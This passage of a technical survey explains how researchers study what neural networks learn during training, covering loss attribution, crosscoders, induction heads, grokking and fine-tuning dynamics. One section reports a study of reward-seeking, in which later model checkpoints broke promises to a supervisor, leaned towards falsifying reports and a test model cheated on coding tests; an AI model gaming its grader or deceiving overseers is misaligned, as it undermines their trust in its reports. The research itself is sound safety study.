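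Lan and colleagues applied LCA to small image classifiers. They measured the loss on the entire training set, although each update used only a small batch. In an average update, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss moved in a direction that reduced it. The same parameters alternated between reducing and increasing the loss, and the overall loss fell steadily because the reductions slightly outweighed the increases.

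In one network, the first and last layers increased the loss over the whole run. Freezing the last layer at its starting values improved the final result, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss less. A parameter's share of the change in loss describes its contribution to the actual run and may be a poor estimate of what would happen if that parameter were frozen.

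### POLCA: finding changes that cancel out

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extends LCA with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). POLCA treats each example separately, and it can divide the change in loss among any perpendicular directions in parameter space. A direction is a combination of parameter changes, such as raising one weight while lowering two others. Using directions helps because a skill may depend on thousands of parameters changing together.

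POLCA first chooses the directions. At regular intervals during training, it computes the direction in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Each new direction must be perpendicular to those already chosen. POLCA later drops any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, since the rise probably reflects the parameters swinging back and forth.

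It then measures how much each example's loss changed along each direction. For example $x$, direction $b$ and the interval between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$, the main term is

$$\big(b \cdot g_t(x)\big)\,\big(b \cdot d_t\big),$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the gradient of the example's loss at checkpoint $t$ and $d_t$ lists how far each parameter moved during the interval. The left factor is the slope of the example's loss in direction $b$, and the right factor is how far the parameters moved in that direction. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding up these values over time gives a separate learning curve for each example and direction.

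Finally, a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. It does this separately for each direction, so an example that needs several skills can belong to several clusters.

To see how changes can cancel out, consider two invented tokens and two directions during one interval.

| Change in loss | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
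| Token B | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.10 |

The average loss along direction 1 barely changes, although the loss on both tokens changed a lot. Token B's learning curve is flat because its loss rose along one direction and fell equally along the other. Splitting the loss by token would therefore show the change in A but not the changes in B.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether it would separate digits that require carrying a 1 from those that don't. They used 50 directions and followed 5,000 output digits through 10,000 training steps, with checkpoints at most 20 steps apart. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but no cluster had more than 51% of digits involving a carry. That is about what chance would produce, since random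 sums require a carry into the tens or hundreds place nearly half the time. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% of digits involved a carry, compared with 79% in the best cluster from LCA applied to individual parameters.

POLCA also found changes that ordinary loss curves did not show. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps, but 36% of the POLCA clusters had their sharpest change after that point, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

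The 97% figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it is the best result from clustering along many directions, whereas the ordinary loss curves allowed only one attempt. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering to perform well on this task. Even random directions produced a cluster with 90% carries, so the choice of direction may matter less for finding the skill than expected from the theory. The choice matters much more for finding late changes, which appeared in only 3% of the clusters from random directions.

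They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained cases where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction produced a cluster of appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France") and a cluster of similar-looking phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these clusters fell along this direction, the loss on the other rose, usually by less. The ordinary loss curves of both clusters remained smooth.

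A cluster shows that the losses on a group of examples changed at similar times along the same direction, but not that the model uses one mechanism for all of them or that movement in this direction created the skill. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers chose the final labels by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster, and a different reader might have described them differently. Before clustering, the method discards tokens whose loss rose along the direction over the run, which removed about half of them. Clusters are a good source of hypotheses about what the model learned and when, but confirming them requires examining the model's internals or intervening in its training.

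The shares also may not add up to the full change in an example's loss, because 50 directions cover only a small part of a 9-million-dimensional space. POLCA would be difficult to apply to much larger models because it requires closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

### Measuring a disposition across checkpoints

Scoring the same examples at every checkpoint works when the behaviour of interest is visible in the answers. It fails for a model that has learned to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this disposition reward-seeking and introduce a way to track it during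 training.

They used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

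$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The documents must describe a conflict between the grader's preference and the users'. If they described only the grader's preference, the model might adopt the style because it inferred that users would want it too.

The team repeated this for three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. That took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

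The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
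|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

Two checks provide good evidence that the method measures something real. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one particular authority, the method identified the right one on short programming tasks. But on the other three sets of tasks, it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. For the other check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during Redwood's training. That model's average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

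The documents may have affected more than the model's information about the grader. In the honesty test, the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing two copies removes this effect only if it is the same in both. Later checkpoints might also absorb or recall the documents better, but the researchers tested this and other explanations, and none adequately accounted for the trend.

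The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two, and all the evidence about it comes from a single training run. Four checkpoints are enough to show that the disposition grew, but not whether it grew steadily or in a few short periods, or which tasks or updates caused this. The method also can't determine whether a model treats the grader's approval as a goal in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification, because both would produce the same gap.

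## Finding what changed inside the model

Researchers compare a model's internals at different checkpoints to find out what changed inside it, which learning curves alone cannot show. For example, a model that starts to assign a higher probability to "the keys are" than to "the keys is" may have memorised the phrase or learned a rule about plurals.

### Matching features across checkpoints

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to some property of the text. But a direction found at one checkpoint may correspond to a different property at another. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. At an early checkpoint, the first is high for plural nouns and the second for past-tense verbs, but by a later checkpoint they have swapped. If the following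 layers have adjusted to the swap, the model's predictions are unchanged. But a plural detector that uses the first number would respond to past-tense verbs, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had lost its plural feature.

Barez and colleagues call this the correspondence problem. It also affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Training an autoencoder at each checkpoint produces separate dictionaries, and nothing links the entries in one to those in another.

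A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Every checkpoint $c$ reads the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations $x_c$ into a single list of feature strengths $f$. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^c_{\text{dec}} .$$

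Training reduces the reconstruction error, while a penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. In the two-number example, a single plural feature could have the direction (1, 0) at the early checkpoint and (0, 1) at the later one. If the early model had no such feature, the feature's direction at that checkpoint would have a length close to zero.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how three language models, each with about a billion parameters, learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They chose checkpoints near noticeable changes in accuracy or in the middle layer's activations, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time.

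| Model | Training tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

A shared dictionary does not reveal which features the model uses for a task. For this, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the resulting increase in $\ln p(\text{wrong verb}) - \ln p(\text{correct verb})$, so a positive effect means the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

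$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|} .$$

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, its shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Because the formula uses absolute values, effects of +0.5 and −0.5 give equal shares, even though the feature went from helping to hurting.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Many of the important early features responded to particular pieces of words. One detected "-ans", as in "vans", and had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82 at the same points. The way the model handled agreement therefore kept changing long after its accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, the early checkpoint had a feature for main verbs in English only, whereas later checkpoints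 had more features that were shared across languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

To check the measure, the researchers removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time. The relative indirect effect predicted which checkpoint's performance would fall more, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate, but it doesn't test the descriptions of the features. The researchers wrote those themselves after reading the passages that activated each feature most strongly, without seeing the feature's shares, which reduces one source of bias. Many early features had no clear interpretation, so the apparent progress from word pieces to grammar may partly reflect which features people can describe.

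The crosscoder also captures the finished model less well than the early checkpoints. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions, Pythia's loss rose by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint but by 0.54 at the 286-billion-token checkpoint. Training each three-checkpoint crosscoder took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU, so applying the method to all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take a lot of compute.

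In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoided the correspondence problem by attaching features to parts of images. They used the final model to group image patches into 32 types, then measured how much each earlier checkpoint relied on each type. A network learning handwritten digits could tell 7 from 2 and 6 early on, but took longer to tell it from 1 and 9, which share more strokes with it. Because the types come from the final model, this method could miss a pattern that mattered only early in training.

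### Induction heads

Researchers understand a few mechanisms well enough to follow them through training without a general dictionary of features. The best-known example in language models is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the transformer components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends to the token after the earlier B, which is C, and raises the logit of C as the next token.

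This usually takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer gives each token information about the one before it, so C carries the information that it comes after B. At the second B, the induction head attends to the token with that information, which is C, and copies it. The rule works for any tokens, even in random sequences the model has never seen.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions, with a simple score:

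$$\text{score} = \text{average loss at token 500} - \text{average loss at token 50}.$$

A more negative score means the model benefits more from the additional context. In models with at least two layers, this benefit was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens and reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion. As the benefit grew, induction heads formed and the training loss had a visible bump. The benefit then stayed near 0.4, so the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (geometric average) at position 500 as at position 50.

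The same internal change lowered the loss on some tokens and raised it on others. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The matching timing does not establish that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, and they suggested that the improvement might instead have come from a more general ability to combine information across layers. They got stronger evidence by removing induction heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, this eliminated nearly all the in-context learning.

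They also intervened in how the heads form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the "smeared key" design, each head can mix a token's key $k_j$ with the previous token's key:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the model learns $\alpha$ separately for each head. The key for C can now include information about B without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads are responsible for the improvement, one-layer models should now be able to learn in context, and deeper models might do so sooner. Both happened.

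A one-layer model cannot combine heads from different layers, so the one-layer result shows that the improvement doesn't require a general ability to do so. The evidence is weaker for large models, where the modification made less difference and other mechanisms may contribute. A constant score after 5 billion tokens also doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same. Predictions at token 50 kept improving, so predictions at token 500 had to improve too for the gap to stay constant.

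### Why the change was sudden

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how these heads form. They gave small two-layer transformers two images with random labels, then asked for the label of a third image that matched one of the first two. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, then jumped to almost 100%.

Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, but the model was about as accurate without it, because the weaker heads together could replace it. Removing one head at a time would therefore make almost all of them look unimportant.

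Barez and colleagues attribute the sudden jump in this experiment to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually. But gradual contributions add up to a gradual total, unless the measure has a threshold. Singh and colleagues also trained models with only one active head in the second layer, and each still changed suddenly, usually later than the full model did.

A better explanation is that the effects of the mechanism's parts multiply. Singh and colleagues introduced clamping, a method that holds part of a computation in its finished form throughout training. They identified three parts: passing information from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Copying improved smoothly when they clamped the other two parts, and matching came closer to improving smoothly than it had without clamping. When all three had to develop together,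 there was a long plateau and then a jump.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let the parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$. The slope with respect to $a$ is $-(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three strengths are 0.1, the slope is about −0.01, so $a$ barely changes. If $a$ is still 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the slope is −0.9, about 90 times steeper. Each strength therefore grows slowly until the others are large enough, and then all three grow faster together.

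This account also helps explain when the jump happens. Using more kinds of image slowed only matching, using more labels slowed only copying, and either change delayed the jump. The models were very small and the task was artificial, but the intervention lasted throughout training, so it provides better causal evidence than comparing saved checkpoints.

### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking is a delayed change in which a model learns its training examples quickly but only much later begins to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the model trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest until about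 epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

The finished model adds numbers by rotating around a circle, much as 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. It represents each number by the sines and cosines of several angles, then combines them so that the logit for an answer $c$ to $a + b$ is approximately

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\Big).$$

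Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency $k$, the closest wrong answer would reach 0.998, leaving very little margin. The model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer. Removing any of these frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues used this result to define two progress measures, numbers that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits, so it measures how well the circular algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the model does without the algorithm.

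| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both roughly flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, the model's answers barely changed, but it was gradually replacing memorised answers with a general method. The jump came when it removed the remaining memorisation, which had been interfering with its answers to new sums. An explanation that covered only the jump would identify the cleanup and miss the 8,000 epochs in which the model built the algorithm. (A kernel analysis of grokking, described later, adds up the effects of the updates themselves.)

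Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, appears to drive both later phases. The circular algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so shrinking the weights favours it. Models trained with less weight decay grokked later, and those trained without weight decay or any other regularisation never grokked.

Nanda and colleagues defined these measures after they knew how the finished model worked, so someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to keep. The measures explain a past change very well but, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, can't predict when a future one will happen. A later section covers prospective tests of early warnings.

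*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task. Different operations may also need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of important frequencies tracks grokking well for addition, while a different measure works for multiplication.

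*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains why multiplication had looked messy. The model turns multiplication into addition with discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by these exponents shows that the model again uses only a few frequencies, although it seems to use all of them when the numbers are in their ordinary order. A progress measure based on the ordinary order could therefore miss a simple mechanism as it forms.

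Internal changes have also preceded improvements in behaviour on tasks other than arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on a language model trained to fill in missing words. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing them delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau.

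### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient (LLC) without knowing what mechanism they are looking for, unlike the measures for induction heads and grokking. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a solution. If many combinations of parameters can change without affecting the loss, the LLC is low, and the solution is simple in this sense.

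The formal definition is about volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

| Loss near the minimum | Low-loss region | LLC | When $\epsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller, the region shrinks by a factor of |
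|---|---|---|---|
| $w^4$ | Length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | ¼ | 3.2 |
| $w^2$ | Length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | ½ | 10 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Area $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 100 |

A third parameter with no effect on the loss would leave the LLC in the last row at 1. The LLC is therefore a little like half the number of parameters that matter, but it also differs between a flat-bottomed valley such as $w^4$ and an ordinary one.

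For a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by letting the parameters wander randomly near a checkpoint $w^*$, with a preference for low loss and a penalty for moving too far away:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at } w^*\big] .$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference for low loss. If many directions are flat, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

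In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of a language model with 3 million parameters. They used brief plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for other changes during each stage. The model first learned which tokens often follow each other, then longer common phrases. Heads that attend to the previous token formed next, followed by induction heads. The stages found with the LLC thus included the formation of the induction mechanism, without a test designed to detect it. Repeating the training with different seeds gave similar stages.

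The theory behind this method comes from Bayesian statistics, which weighs solutions by how well they fit the data. With $n$ examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the smallest value of $n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \ln n$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 50. The simple solution has the smaller value until there are about 3,200 examples, after which the preference switches abruptly to the complex one. But ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the connection is not yet understood. Their results show that changes in the LLC coincide with internal changes, so "drives" in their title is too strong.

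*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports two stages in which the LLC increased and two in which it decreased. A falling LLC may mean that a model is simplifying a solution it already has, which would not be visible from a flat loss curve.

The estimates also have technical limits. The definition applies at a minimum of the loss, but a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when they kept the random movement close to the checkpoint. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found the estimator accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Mathematicians can calculate the true answer for those networks but not for a large transformer, so the estimates for a large transformer can't be checked in the same way.

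A single LLC shows that a model changed, but not which component was responsible. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) addresses this by varying the parameters of one head at a time, or by measuring the loss on only one kind of text. The paper reports that heads with similar roles had similar curves over training. The method also led to the discovery of a circuit for common groups of tokens that need not be next to each other. But each estimate needs its own sampling run, so 16 heads at 100 checkpoints would need 1,600 runs. Researchers have so far demonstrated the method only on small models, and matched the changes to known events only after training.

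### Stable behaviour, changing components

The components that produce a prediction can change even when the prediction stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens. One task described John and Mary going shopping and John then handing someone a drink, and the model had to name the recipient, Mary. In the finished models, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output.

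In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance remained stable. Similarly, on a task involving years, the main head for finding the next item in a series lost that role late in training, just as another head became better at it.

If one head's contribution to the logit falls from 2 to 0 while another's rises from 1 to 3, the total stays at 3 even though the mechanism producing it has changed. A claim that a particular head produces the answer may therefore apply only to the checkpoint where researchers tested it.

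The overall algorithm persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that currently performed each role and measured how much the next step depended on them. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. However, other mechanisms may also contribute, and the researchers designed the scores around the algorithm they had found in the finished model. All their evidence comes from one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

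Heads can also switch to a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads later became function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. These heads became the main source of the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. The induction mechanism may therefore explain how a model first learned to use its context, but not how it does so once trained.

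## How one training update changes other predictions

The optimiser calculates each update from a few training examples, but the update changes parameters that the model uses for every input, so training on one patient's record also changes the predictions for other patients. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) use a formula for this effect to explain some odd results of training language models.

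### The AKG decomposition

Let $x_u$ be the training example in the update, and $x_o$ the input whose prediction we observe. The model gives each input a list of $V$ logits, $z(x)$, and softmax turns them into probabilities, $\pi(x)$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of slopes $\partial z(x)/\partial\theta$, which describes how each logit responds to each parameter, and let $G$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the logits of $x_u$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $J(x_u)^\top G$, so plain gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta J(x_u)^\top G$. The logits of the observed input then change by about

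$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx J(x_o)\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \underbrace{J(x_o) J(x_u)^\top}_{K}\, G .$$

To get from logits to log-probabilities, we multiply by the slope of the softmax, $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x_o)^\top$. The result is

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G .$$

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this the AKG decomposition and compares it to an analysis of forces, where $G$ is the force and $A$ and $K$ determine how it acts on another prediction.

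| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | $\pi(x_u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 elsewhere | How far the prediction for the training example is from its label |
| $K$ | $J(x_o)J(x_u)^\top$ | How far the same parameter changes move both inputs' logits |
| $A$ | $I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x_o)^\top$ | The adjustment that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 |

The formula for $G$ applies to the usual logarithmic loss. $K$ is known as the empirical neural tangent kernel.

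The small sepsis model has one logit, so $K$ is a single number, $x_{u1}x_{o1} + x_{u2}x_{o2} + 1$. In the earlier update, the model predicted a 50% risk for the patient with readings $(1, 0.5)$, who had sepsis, so $G = -0.5$. With $\eta = 0.4$, every other patient's logit changes by $0.2K$.

| Patient's readings | $K$ | Change in logit | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the training example | 2.25 | +0.45 | 50% | 61% |
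| (2, 1.1) | 3.55 | +0.71 | 90% | 95% |
| (0.8, −0.5) | 1.55 | +0.31 | 10% | 13% |
| (−2, −1) | −1.50 | −0.30 | 0.25% | 0.18% |

The logit changes most for a patient who was not in the update, because that patient's readings are more extreme. But this patient's risk rises by only 5 percentage points, because it was already close to 100%. The last patient's readings are on the opposite side of normal, so $K$ is negative and the risk falls.

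In larger models, $K$ can connect inputs that people would want to keep separate. For example, training a network on a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to call a 9 a 4. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which language models refuse harmless requests. Training a model to refuse a question about killing a person could also make it refuse one about killing a computer process, because the two questions share many words and thus use many of the same parameters. The paper analyses only the first token of each response. It still approximates $K$, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $K$ has 2.5 billion entries for every pair of prompts.

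### When the formula holds

The formula leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, so it is accurate only for small steps. For the patient at 90%, it predicts that the log of the risk will rise by 0.071, but the actual rise is 0.052. In this example, the logits are exactly right and the whole error comes from the softmax. In a deep network, the logits also depend nonlinearly on the parameters, which adds another error.

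For a single update, we can calculate $K$ at the current parameters, so its stability matters only when researchers use one value of $K$ to reason about many updates. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that $K$ stays constant during training in certain infinitely wide networks, but this isn't guaranteed in real networks. Ren tracked the size of $K$ between different handwritten digits while a network trained and found it relatively stable. This supports using $K$ as a rough guide to which digits affect each other, but two matrices of the same size can change predictions in different directions.

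An earlier value of $K$ is more likely to stay accurate during fine-tuning, which usually consists of a limited number of small updates to a model that already works. It is less likely to stay accurate when a new mechanism forms. For example, before induction heads exist, training on one repeated sequence may do little to improve predictions on another. Once the heads form, predictions on both sequences depend on them, and a value of $K$ computed beforehand would not reflect that connection.

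A prediction can reverse direction during training even when $K$ is stable, because $G$ changes. Suppose an image dataset with ten classes contains 20 similar pictures of cats and one more that somebody mislabelled as a dog. Let $K$ be 1 between a picture and itself and 0.5 between two of these pictures, and ignore effects between different logits. At the start, every class has a probability of 10%, so each correctly labelled picture pushes the mislabelled picture's "cat" logit up by $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, or 9 in total. The wrong label pushes its "dog" logit up by only 0.9. Once the model gives the correctly labelled pictures a 99% probability of being cats, their combined push falls to $20 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.1$, while the push from the wrong label is close to 1. The prediction for the mislabelled picture therefore moves towards "cat" at first and later turns towards "dog".

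Ren found such zig-zag paths in image classifiers and used them to improve training labels. The method, Filter-KD, averages a model's predictions over training and uses the averages to teach a second model. For the mislabelled picture, the average retains some of the model's early predictions that it shows a cat.

### The squeezing effect

Some training methods lower the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update pushes down the last one. The loss is now $+\ln \pi_4$, so its slope is $G = e_4 - \pi$. A step of size 1 directly on the logits changes them by $\pi - e_4$, which is +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Softmax then gives the probabilities in the third column.

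| Option | Before | After | Before, if option 4 is common | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.50 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.14 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.06 | 0.053 |
| 4 (pushed down) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.124 |

Option 1's probability rose by 0.103, but option 4's fell by only 0.008 because it was already close to zero. Nearly all of the gain came from options 2 and 3, which the update didn't target. Their logits rose, but less than option 1's, so their probabilities fell after softmax normalisation. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

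The last two columns show the same calculation with option 4 starting at 0.30. Option 4 now loses 0.176, which accounts for most of option 1's gain. Options 2 and 3 lose 4% and 11% of their probability, compared with 30% and 38% before. Squeezing is therefore worst when an update pushes down an output the model was already very unlikely to produce.

Repeated updates make the problem worse, because pushing down several different unlikely answers keeps adding probability to the same most likely answer. Pushing up several different answers spreads probability among them instead. Ren's thesis gives this contrast the heading "Positive Gradients Scatter, Negative Unite".

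### Why preferred answers become less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred ($y^+$) and one that they rejected ($y^-$). Its loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the answers. Only that difference matters, so the loss can improve while both answers become less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, let the log-probability of the preferred answer fall by 5 and that of the rejected one by 18. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.24, although the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before.

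The loss permits this outcome, but that doesn't explain why it happens. Ren and Sutherland attribute it to squeezing, which can make even the desired outputs less likely when DPO runs for too long.

Training on a preferred and a rejected answer does not always cause squeezing. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, preferring option 2 gives the push $e_2 - \pi$ and rejecting option 4 gives $\pi - e_4$. The $\pi$ terms cancel, leaving $e_2 - e_4$. Starting from the original four probabilities, option 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.41 without squeezing.

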